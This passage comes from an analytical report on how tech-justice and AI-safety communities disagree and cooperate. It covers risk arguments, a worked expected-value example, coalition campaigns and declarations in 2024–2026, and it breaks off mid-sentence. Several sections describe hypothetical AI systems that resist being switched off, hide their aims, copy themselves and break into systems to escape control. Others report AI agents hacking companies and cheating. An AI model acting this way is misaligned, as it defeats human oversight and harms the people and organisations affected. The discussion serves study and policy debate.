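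The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. In one exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Nobody has a precise model of whether AI will erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor count that among the harms worth worrying about. Ruling out concerns that lack such a model would also rule out several present-day ones.

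The reply works against anyone who concludes that the danger is not a valid concern, because an unknown probability can be high as well as low. But it does not make the estimates reliable, since two careful forecasters might put the probability at 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent and recommend very different budgets.

A related complaint is that no observation could prove people who worry about existential risk wrong. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public figures' opinions on AI risk into separate premises, contrasts Andreessen, who says the arguments for existential risk contain no testable claims, with Yudkowsky, who describes a specific path to disaster. Two of Yudkowsky's premises are that developers train AI on computers connected to the internet and that security systems have flaws a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit. People can check premises like these, and the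 break-ins of 2026 support the second, but nobody can safely test the last step, in which an escaped system kills everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so some experts' fears of extinction do not justify requiring licences to build AI. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against entrenched bias would pass the same test, since people also disagree about what counts as bias. Those rules are at least easier to justify to a sceptic, because their supporters can point to identifiable victims.

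Measures against one danger can also make the other worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would strengthen the largest companies. They prefer *resilience*, or preparing society to limit and recover from damage, partly by making AI widely available for defence. They concede that open models might also make a superintelligence harder to control. The AI Futures Project replies that most serious proposals restrain the big companies first and make exceptions for open models, and so would reduce both dangers.

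### The case for putting catastrophe first

Scale matters only if there is a real chance of catastrophe. Häggström calls this the core issue in the whole dispute, and sets out the basic case:

1. It is possible to build a machine far better than people at the mental skills needed to take over the world.
2. Developers could do so in the fairly near future.
3. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may pursue very different goals at people's expense.

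If all three are true, companies that keep building more capable systems without solving alignment are risking human extinction. To support the first premise, Häggström points out that evolution produced human intelligence through crude trial and error, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design. For the second, he notes that in 2020 a detailed and respected forecast put the median date for AI that could transform the world about 30 years away, but by 2024 many people in leading laboratories expected it within ten.

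Two ideas support the third premise. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone wouldn't make it kind. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have a reason to resist anyone who tried to turn it off, and to hide its aims until it was strong enough to overcome them. Häggström concedes that none of this is a proof, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore it.

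Some critics grant that a superintelligence could be hostile but expect people to stop it in time. They assume that it could become dangerous only after passing several checkpoints, and that people could intervene at each one. Developers could decline to build it, as the psychologist Steven Pinker recommends. Governments could keep it away from weapons. It would also depend on people for electricity and computer chips until machines could run the whole economy, and people could switch it off.

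Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are weak because a machine far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They are more hopeful about the earlier checkpoint, when developers decide whether to build it. But developers would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to stop, and no frontier laboratory paused when the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for it.

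Their reply assumes a machine with almost unlimited abilities, so it is less convincing about the weaker systems that would come first. People might well catch one of those, but that would help only if companies and governments then changed what they were doing.

If AI could cause human extinction, the argument from scale is that preventing it deserves priority even if it is fairly unlikely, because every death matters and extinction would kill about eight billion people. The death toll is hard to dispute, but the conclusion also depends on whether extra money would make extinction less likely. If nobody knows how to reduce the danger, the next million pounds may be better spent on other harms.

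A second reason to put extinction first is that it is irreversible. After most disasters the survivors can compensate victims and change the law, but extinction would leave no survivors. Swoboda and colleagues argue that people would probably have only one chance to get their response to a superintelligence right. A tech justice advocate can answer that many present harms are irreversible for the people who suffer them, as Christopher Gatlin's time in jail is for him. Some political harms might also last very long, and philosophers such as Toby Ord count a dystopia from which humanity could never recover as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a permanent surveillance state would be among the top concerns of both communities.

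The third reason is that prevention has to start before the harm occurs. The AI Futures Project compares AI to COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the rapid spread in Wuhan, from "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. Anyone who waited until the base-raters were convinced lost time. The project also mentions antibiotic resistance, which doctors could have slowed by prescribing fewer antibiotics decades ago.

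People remember the warnings that came true, but the project itself cites one that did not, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It responds that deep uncertainty never justifies acting as if safety were certain. That is right, and it supports some preparation, but it leaves open how much. For example, a country can stockpile masks without closing its schools every time a new virus appears.

The last reason is neglect. The first researchers in a field tend to take the easiest and most useful problems, so an extra researcher usually achieves more in a small field than in a crowded one. The AI Futures Project says that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences.

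Whether that ratio is right depends on what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller's totals are much more even, but they count a lot of ordinary engineering as safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found few papers on systems that resist being shut down, but even fewer on the abuse of data workers, so neglect is a reason to fund some tech justice research too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue instead that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

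Another argument is that AI could cause a catastrophe but that this risk needs no special attention. Swoboda and colleagues call it the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as greed, carelessness and gullibility. Society already has good reasons to guard against those failings, so it has little need to devote many resources to machine takeover scenarios.

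They reply that the first premise is either doubtful or empty. Several teams could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If such cases all count as human frailty, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most may require studying the takeover scenarios. The argument is still useful in practice, because a company that rewards caution and listens to its critics would probably cause fewer harms of every kind.

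### Two programmes with the same budget

A simplified example shows how these arguments work together. A foundation can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A has a 90 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected benefit is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 lives. Programme B slightly lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people. If it lowers that chance by one in ten million, its expected benefit is 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800 lives, and A is better. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, its expected benefit is 8,000 lives, and B is almost nine times as good as A.

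The two programmes are equal when B lowers the chance of human extinction by about one in 8.9 million. Nobody can measure a research grant's effect on that chance so precisely. The reduction equals the chance of extinction multiplied by the share of that risk B removes, and both numbers are unknown. If the chance is 10 per cent, B has to remove only about one part in 890,000 of the risk to match A. If the chance is one in 100,000, B has to remove more than 1 per cent of the risk, which is a great deal for one grant.

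This calculation counts every life equally. Suppose instead that the foundation gives double weight to the worst-off tenth of the world's population, and that everyone A would save belongs to that tenth. A's score doubles to 1,800. B's score rises by only a tenth, because a tenth of the people it would save are among the worst-off.

| Programme | Expected lives saved | Score with double weight for the worst-off |
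|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1,800 |
| B, if it cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million | 800 | 880 |
| B, if it cuts the risk by 1 in 5 million | 1,600 | 1,760 |
| B, if it cuts the risk by 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 8,800 |

Double weight changes the ranking only in the third row, where B saves more lives but A now scores slightly higher. In general, it changes the ranking when B's effect is between about one in 8.9 million and one in 4.9 million, a narrow range compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

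At one in a million, the foundation would have to give each of the worst-off more than 72 times the weight of anyone else for A to be the better choice. If the worst-off made up an eighth of the population instead of a tenth, no weight would be enough, because B would be expected to save 1,000 of them and A only 900. Concern for the powerless is therefore a reason to choose A only if B's effect is small enough.

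Longtermism changes the result much more. If the foundation also counts a thousand future people for everyone alive today, B saves about 800,000 expected lives at one in ten million, and it still saves more than A at one in eight billion. This is why critics find longtermism alarming. But B can also save more expected lives than A when the foundation counts only living people.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that even the direction of B's effect is uncertain. A programme meant to make AI safer might help companies build dangerous systems sooner, or concentrate power in fewer hands. Suppose B has a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The two effects mostly cancel, leaving an expected reduction of one in ten million, so A is better again. If the chances are 60 and 40 per cent, B saves an expected 1,600 lives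 and is the better choice. A difference of five percentage points in someone's confidence that the programme helps can therefore change which option they should choose.

Some people would choose A even if they knew B had the higher expected benefit, because A will probably save somebody and B will almost certainly change nothing. That preference is reasonable for someone who wants to see results from a single grant, but it is harder to defend as a rule for a government. If a thousand programmes each cut the risk by one in a million and their effects add up, together they cut it by one in a thousand, saving eight million lives in expectation. A government that judged each programme separately by its chance of making a difference would fund none of them.

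## Arguments that both sets of concerns can be held together

A foundation that has to choose between two programmes may still believe that both dangers are real. Many writers go further and say that tech justice and AI safety belong together, but they mean different things by this, and each claim needs its own support. Some mean only that both concerns can be justified. Others mean that the two dangers share causes, that the same measures would reduce both, or that the two communities should work together.

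The town with lead in its pipes and a weak dam upstream shows why. Both dangers can be real, since lead in the water doesn't make the dam any safer. They share a cause if a negligent water authority let the pipes and the dam decay, but not if builders laid the lead pipes a century ago and an earthquake cracked the dam. A strict inspection law could help with both problems even if their causes were unrelated, and the council might have to pay for two separate repairs even if the cause was shared. Parents worried about lead and farmers below the dam could campaign for the law together or write to the council separately.

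### Consistent claims and shared causes

A person can believe, without contradiction, that face recognition errors have put innocent people in jail and that a future AI system may escape human control. A contradiction arises only if they add another claim, such as that no machine could ever pursue a goal its makers did not intend.

The claim that the dangers share causes needs evidence about how each one arises. Bristow and colleagues list three causes that worry both communities: competitive pressure, limited accountability and the difficulty of controlling AI systems. Some campaigners blame nearly all the dangers on a single cause, the power of a few AI companies to take risks with other people's lives. Some of the evidence fits this view. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing short to beat Google, and the same haste could lead a company to release a much more dangerous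 model.

Other cases are harder to blame on companies. A tax authority pursued the Dutch parents, and police officers made the wrongful arrests. A publicly owned laboratory with no commercial rivals could also build a system whose goals it had misunderstood. Curbing the companies would therefore reduce only some of the harms of each kind.

Roytburg and Miller take the broad support for the 2023 pause letter as evidence of a shared objection to unconstrained AI, though some of the best-known people in AI ethics attacked the letter within days. They also argue that a truly safe system must be just, and that a just system must be robust and controllable. The second claim is convincing, because a benefits system that fails unpredictably can't treat claimants fairly. The first is true only if "safe" already includes "just", since a hiring agent can be obedient and still favour recruits like the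 current staff.

### Four dimensions in place of two

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" make the two sets of concerns look further apart than they are. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" can make people who study bias sound short-sighted, although bias will be around for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" may also be wrong, since failures to control AI could do serious harm within a decade.

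Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers had defined the terms inconsistently. A 2017 career guide defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mostly when AI is much more advanced. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted to bridge the two communities, partly used certainty. In 2019 they contrasted immediate challenges that have "fairly clear players and parameters" with less certain ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

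- *Capabilities:* whether the issue involves current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts:* whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future.
- *Certainty:* whether people understand the issue well or have to speculate.
- *Extremity:* whether to study effects of every size or mainly the very large ones.

Each dimension is a scale with many positions between its ends. Most of the best-documented cases are more recent than the scheme, but it is easy to apply to them:

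| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after face recognition errors | Current | Immediate | High | Severe for each victim, few known victims |
| Surveillance that changes what people expect to keep private | Current | Possibly lasting for generations | Moderate | Potentially whole populations |
| The 2026 break-ins by AI agents | Current | Immediate | High | A small number of organisations |
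| An AI system that takes control from people | Much more advanced | Permanent | Low | Everyone |

The break-ins are a central subject in AI safety, although they are near-term on every dimension. Tech justice focuses heavily on surveillance, whose effects could outlast today's software by decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect the long-term effects of present systems because the subject fits neither label. They ask, for example, whether current algorithms could make some inequalities irreversible. Both say they mostly research this area, so they have an interest in calling it neglected.

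The scheme can also clarify what an argument is about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that it was no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for worrying never assumed it was imminent. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed more about whether work on the danger was important and feasible yet than about when superhuman AI would arrive. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, expressed that doubt about early work by comparing the danger to overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot.

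Charting the concerns on four dimensions makes it easier to see that they are compatible, but it doesn't show how likely an AI takeover is. A researcher who puts a takeover on the chart has to decide first that advanced AI might be capable of one, which many people in AI ethics deny.

### A chain from ordinary harms to collapse

A bolder argument is that ordinary harms could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor, and contrasts it with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

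The idea of a slow catastrophe is not foreign to AI safety. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes people losing influence over society step by step, points out that Bostrom wrote in 2002 about a "whimper", a long erosion of humanity's potential or core values. Kasirzadeh's contribution is to start from harms that ethics researchers already study, such as manipulation, surveillance and violations of rights. Her illustration is a scenario set in 2040, and one chain in it runs as follows:

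1. AI-generated fakes and personalised propaganda fill public debate until people no longer trust the same sources.
2. Divided societies become worse at dealing with emergencies.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.
4. The blackouts crash unstable markets, and people who already distrust each other riot.
5. Governments fail to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation never recovers.

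The loss of trust is plausible but hard to measure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic and acceptable by itself, but together they might make other explanations harder to consider. If the person becomes isolated, the chatbot may be a cause, or the person may be using it because they were already lonely.

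Research on social media supports part of the mechanism. One study that Li and colleagues cite found that people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it later. Another found that the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents and negative for others. Li and colleagues therefore don't assume that repeated use of AI is harmful, and they call for studies that follow users over time.

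The idea that division weakens a society's response to emergencies has better support. Bristow and colleagues cite the COVID-19 pandemic and climate change as cases where politicisation can undermine collective action. The cyberattack scenario has much weaker support. AI agents have broken into real companies, but power grids on different continents mostly run separately, so the attackers would have to succeed several times at once.

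An attack that large also fits the hypothesis awkwardly. Kasirzadeh says that once society is fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could start the collapse, but the attack in her scenario blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster even in a society with high trust and stable markets. The earlier harms make recovery harder, but the attack causes much of the damage, so the scenario is closer to a decisive catastrophe than its label suggests.

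Blackouts can spread and disrupt an economy, but the last step of the argument, from disorder to permanent collapse, is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a crisis spreads, but not why nobody would recover from it. It can also allow places that escaped the worst to send help.

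Small changes in the probability of each step can greatly change the probability of a long sequence. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous steps had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities. Other sequences could also end in collapse, so the total risk would be higher than the risk from this one.

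Petr Jedlička, at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people in such scenarios hardly fight back. Jedlička says that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes the risks worse and leaves out protest, new institutions and differences between countries. For example, screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, Detroit cut police face recognition searches, and the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. A society that corrects itself in this way may never reach the third step.

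This criticism is mostly right but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says researchers still need to model when corrective feedback stops working. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more surveillance. Jedlička does not find resistance entirely reassuring either, because conflict between people who depend on AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it could itself be a serious disruption.

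The accumulative hypothesis is therefore a reason to investigate how harms combine, but it is not yet evidence that they are leading to collapse. Even if it is correct, it doesn't imply that one remedy would work for both dangers. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules on nuclear weapons, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. She recommends addressing accumulating harms through many regulators who each watch one sector and share their findings.

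Tech justice advocates may also dislike the reason it gives for caring about their work. Kasirzadeh accepts that many social harms don't threaten civilisation. A wrongful arrest matters even if it doesn't affect anyone's survival, and a funder who supported only work on harms that might lead to extinction would neglect people like Christopher Gatlin.

### Agreement on a measure without agreement on reasons

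Two groups can support the same law without agreeing about the danger it addresses. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow an idea from constitutional law called an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which the parties agree on what to do and set aside their reasons for doing it. They recommend it when the underlying disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They say such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

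Stix and Maas suggest that agreements of this kind could cover the publication of research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that secretly steers or monitors people. A tech justice advocate and an AI safety researcher could both support a law requiring disclosure of such secret steering or monitoring. The advocate might want the law because hidden monitoring takes away workers' control over their lives, while the researcher might fear that a future government could use similar tools to impose its values on every later generation.

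When tech justice advocates and safety researchers support the same law for different reasons, those reasons start to matter once someone proposes a change to it. Suppose a company asks for an exemption for a small, old program that tracks warehouse staff. The safety researcher may agree, because a program that weak can't entrench a government. The tech justice advocate will refuse, because the law is meant to protect the warehouse staff. Stix and Maas call such agreements potentially brittle, since the parties haven't worked out where their agreement ends.

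They also warn that a quick deal on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different one. A badly drafted agreement may use a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They therefore want agreements to name specific actions, such as a certification scheme with listed tests.

Stix and Maas base part of their case on history. Biologists and lawyers who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Stix and Maas think nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to influence policy when they quarrelled in public in 2003. These cases make it plausible that legislators are more likely to act when experts bring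 them one specific request. But three selected cases can't show how often unity works, and the governments that signed the treaty had their own reasons for doing so.

The researcher Seth Baum called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". According to Stix and Maas, he argued that measures to help society withstand future catastrophes often bring benefits now, so people can support them without accepting the long-term reason for them. A hospital's backup generator, for example, is useful in an ordinary power cut as well as in a cyberattack. But this works only for some measures. Testing whether a model would resist being shut down does little for someone rejected by a hiring program.

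In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher separated judgements about particular risks from the politics of risk. With that distinction, a person can think humans are likely to lose control of AI and still object to how executives use fear of it.

More practically, Bristow and colleagues propose that governments assign different concerns to different departments, and that researchers from both sides design tests of the claims they dispute. They also want more "surprising validators", people who say openly when the other side is right. For example, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real. Safety researchers could admit this without changing their beliefs about the danger.

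### Objections to a shared banner

Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, thinks justice advocates should refuse to campaign under the name "AI safety". *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) responds to a speech by Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, who wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to individuals to threats to humanity. Chen accepts that AI should be safe and that the broad phrase is clever politics, but he objects that it turns demands about power into administrative tasks. Officials can require audits, reports and technical standards without asking whether companies should collect so much data or watch their workers so closely.

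Chen takes his precedent from *The First Civil Right*, by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration presented protection for Black Americans against white mobs as part of a "right to safety and security", and defined the danger as "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers then worked to make policing more orderly, while the prison system grew. Chen fears that campaigners against harmful AI will likewise end up checking whether companies have followed the right procedure.

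One historical parallel can't show that the word "safety" must have this effect, but British experience gives Chen some support. The AI Safety Institute dropped bias from its agenda when it became the AI Security Institute, so the broad term did not protect the justice advocates' concerns. Companies can also use the word's breadth. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, a notice about an article in *Science*, describes firms that were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research in 2023 while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

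Chen's argument counts against sharing a name and a programme, but less so against agreeing on a single law, because people can support compulsory audits and still campaign to ban some of the systems that pass them. Legislators might, however, pass the audit law and decide that no further regulation is needed.

Other human rights advocates would rather change what safety means. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* argues that safety is a worthwhile goal only if it covers every group, and that the idea currently distracts from AI's unequal effects. It proposes starting from existing human rights law, with compulsory impact assessments, transparency, and courts or other bodies that can give victims a remedy. It also proposes keeping AI out of some areas of life.

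That last demand is hard to combine with much technical safety work. An engineer can make a police face recognition system more accurate and secure, but an advocate who wants the police to stop using it may see the improvement as a step backwards. The article also warns of a "cumulative buildup of harms", which sounds like Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. But its human rights advocates consider the erosion of rights a harm in itself, which justifies acting whether or not a collapse follows.

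Safety researchers have their own reasons for caution. Bristow and colleagues report a fear that working only on present algorithmic harms resembles rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. A broad agenda can also leave too little time for each problem. Suppose a team has 40 working days to test a model before its release. It could spend ten days on each of four dangers, but if it had to cover ten, it would have only four days for each and would miss a flaw that takes a week to find.

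A large coalition may also make its members less candid, because they avoid saying things their allies would find absurd or offensive. Researchers who expect extinction might stop saying so, and critics of AI companies might soften their criticism of an ally's employer. These are real drawbacks of merging organisations or programmes. They are much smaller when separate organisations keep their own staff and support the same bill, an arrangement close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence.

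### Disagreement about what AI is

Most proposals for reconciliation treat the dispute as one about timing, importance or reasons, but many participants also disagree about what AI is. *Stochastic Parrots* describes language models as systems that reproduce patterns in text without understanding it, while many safety researchers see an early form of an agent that could pursue goals. If the paper is right, making today's models larger would not lead to a dangerous agent, and there may be no such agent at the far end of Prunkl and Whittlestone's scale of capabilities.

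The disagreement extends to people and society. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an analysis of manifestos about AI, found that they differ in the hopes they express for the future, their diagnosis of present society, their view of science and technology, and how much control over the risks they attribute to people. In the stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues describe, ethics researchers hold developers responsible because developers choose what to build, while safety researchers are more likely to think that competition between companies and countries limits those choices. People who hold the first view will want to make companies liable, while those who hold the second may put more effort into an international treaty.

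People can't support some measures without first settling this disagreement. A rule that companies must test whether a model is hiding its goals makes sense only if a model can have goals to hide. Someone who thinks it can't may see the rule as free advertising for the company.

Other measures make sense whether an AI system is seen as an agent or a product. After the break-ins of 2026, legislators could require companies to check that a test system has no connection to the internet, limit the passwords an AI agent can use, and tell anyone whose systems the agent enters. A safety researcher can support these rules as a way to contain a reckless agent, and a critic who sees only a faulty product can support them as a way to hold a careless company responsible for what its software does.

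## Where campaigns have joined forces and where their demands conflict

The two communities had campaigned on the same side over several laws before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. An organisation's signatures, spending and lawsuits are better evidence of its aims than an interview with its director, because joining a campaign takes up staff time and can annoy allies. They are weaker evidence of its beliefs, since people sign the same text for different reasons.

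### Fights over state laws, 2024 and 2025

California's SB 1047, a safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

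Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to write and promote it. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. The other two, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, were closer to tech justice. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020 to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. Economic Security Project Action campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also asked the governor to sign the bill. AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League were not among the sponsors.

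Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, made a version of the distraction argument against it, complaining that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs.

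When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that a model's size and cost don't show whether anyone uses it for important decisions. Many AI ethics researchers would agree with him. But a separate California bill against discrimination by automated decision systems had already stalled that summer, so the veto did nothing for the people Lofgren and Newsom were worried about.

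The alliance was much wider in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. More than 140 organisations signed a letter against the ban, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, and a union of Google workers. Amba Kak, a co-director of AI Now, testified against it in Congress. On the safety side, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against it, and Dario Amodei criticised it in the *New York Times*. Child safety groups and many Republican state officials opposed it too. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

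The campaign against the proposed federal ban on state AI laws was the most successful joint campaign so far. The ban threatened Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination as well as the bills on frontier models in New York and California. Members had to agree on very little, because each group could defend the state laws it liked without taking a position on the others. The campaign therefore shows that the two communities had a common opponent, but not that either would have worked for the other's law.

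State legislators have mostly kept the two subjects in separate bills. In September 2025, California passed a milder successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A year later, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three such laws called recent cheating and hacking by AI agents "a warning shot to us all". President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the only one it criticised by name was Colorado's law on discrimination.

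### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 a coalition tried to put many of these concerns into one text. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles on human control, concentrated power, children and family life, liberty, and corporate responsibility. According to a Future of Life Institute press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the declaration's supporters drafted it in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

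The unions that signed include SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Safety groups such as ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute also signed, as did Public Citizen, Common Cause, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and Tech Justice Law. Another signatory is Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer. Meetali Jain, the director of Tech Justice Law, represented her in her case against Character.AI. Other individual signatories range from Ralph Nader and Susan Rice on the left to Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right.

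Meredith Whittaker is the most surprising signatory. She dismissed existential risk as a ghost story in 2023, yet she endorsed a declaration that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. That condition closely follows an October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, quoted in the AI Safety Newsletter. Whittaker now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and the declaration also includes principles on privacy, monopolies and regulatory capture. Any of these could explain her signature, so it doesn't show that she has changed her mind about extinction.

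Several of the best-known tech justice organisations are missing:

- the AI Now Institute
- DAIR
- the Algorithmic Justice League
- Data & Society
- Fight for the Future
- the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP.

Gebru, Bender and Buolamwini did not sign as individuals either. One signatory, AI for the People, names Saphonia Foster as its founder, so it is probably not the MacArthur-funded justice group of the same name, which Mutale Nkonde founded.

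None of the missing organisations appears to have explained its absence publicly. Some may not have been asked. But the text gives them reasons to hesitate. Its 33 principles don't contain the words "discrimination", "bias" or "racism", or mention data centres or the workers who label training data. Some civil rights groups would also find it hard to appear next to Bannon.

Some safety organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, did not sign either. Yudkowsky did not sign, and Malo Bourgon signed as an individual, but his institute did not. The declaration brought together campaigners from both communities much more than researchers from either.

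The length of the list means little. It has about 300 entries for organisations, but some appear twice and others are small businesses with no connection to AI policy. The supporters' polling is also weak evidence. Hardin reports that 83 per cent of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", but few people would disagree with that, and the figure doesn't show what those who agreed would give up to keep control.

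The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also helped to found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body of more than 50 organisations that wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". The coalition's steering committee includes the Omidyar Network, one of the ten funders of Humanity AI. At least one important funder of work on present harms is therefore helping to run a coalition with a leading safety organisation. Neither AI Now nor the Algorithmic Justice League belongs to the coalition.

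### Calls to slow down in autumn 2026

The next joint demand was for AI companies to slow down. Some of the companies' own staff and chief executives had already called for this. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. According to Fortune (2026), these tools would verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Without them, a company that slowed down would have to trust its competitors to do the same.

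On 12 September, Amodei called on companies to "pace the frontier" by coordinating a slowdown, and Musk and Altman publicly supported him, according to AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Two days later, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and AI developers demanding urgent action on what he called "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

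While Gebru and other critics were telling interviewers that such warnings were a distraction, Fight for the Future's director, Evan Greer, took them seriously. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), published on the same day as Türk's letter, she said that people can't trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say" but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation to hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm. She described unregulated AI as an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", and gave AI agents attacking in swarms as an example of how it could do immense harm.

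Greer, a leading tech justice campaigner, rejects the distraction argument but does not trust the companies. In her statement, she wants Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and she gives the executives no special role in writing the rules.

A larger group went further on 29 September, the day several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the group. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints its statement. The signatories described themselves as working on digital rights, labour rights, racial justice, gender justice and the environment, among other subjects. They demanded that governments immediately stop the development, financing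 and sale of frontier AI, and that the halt last until five conditions are met:

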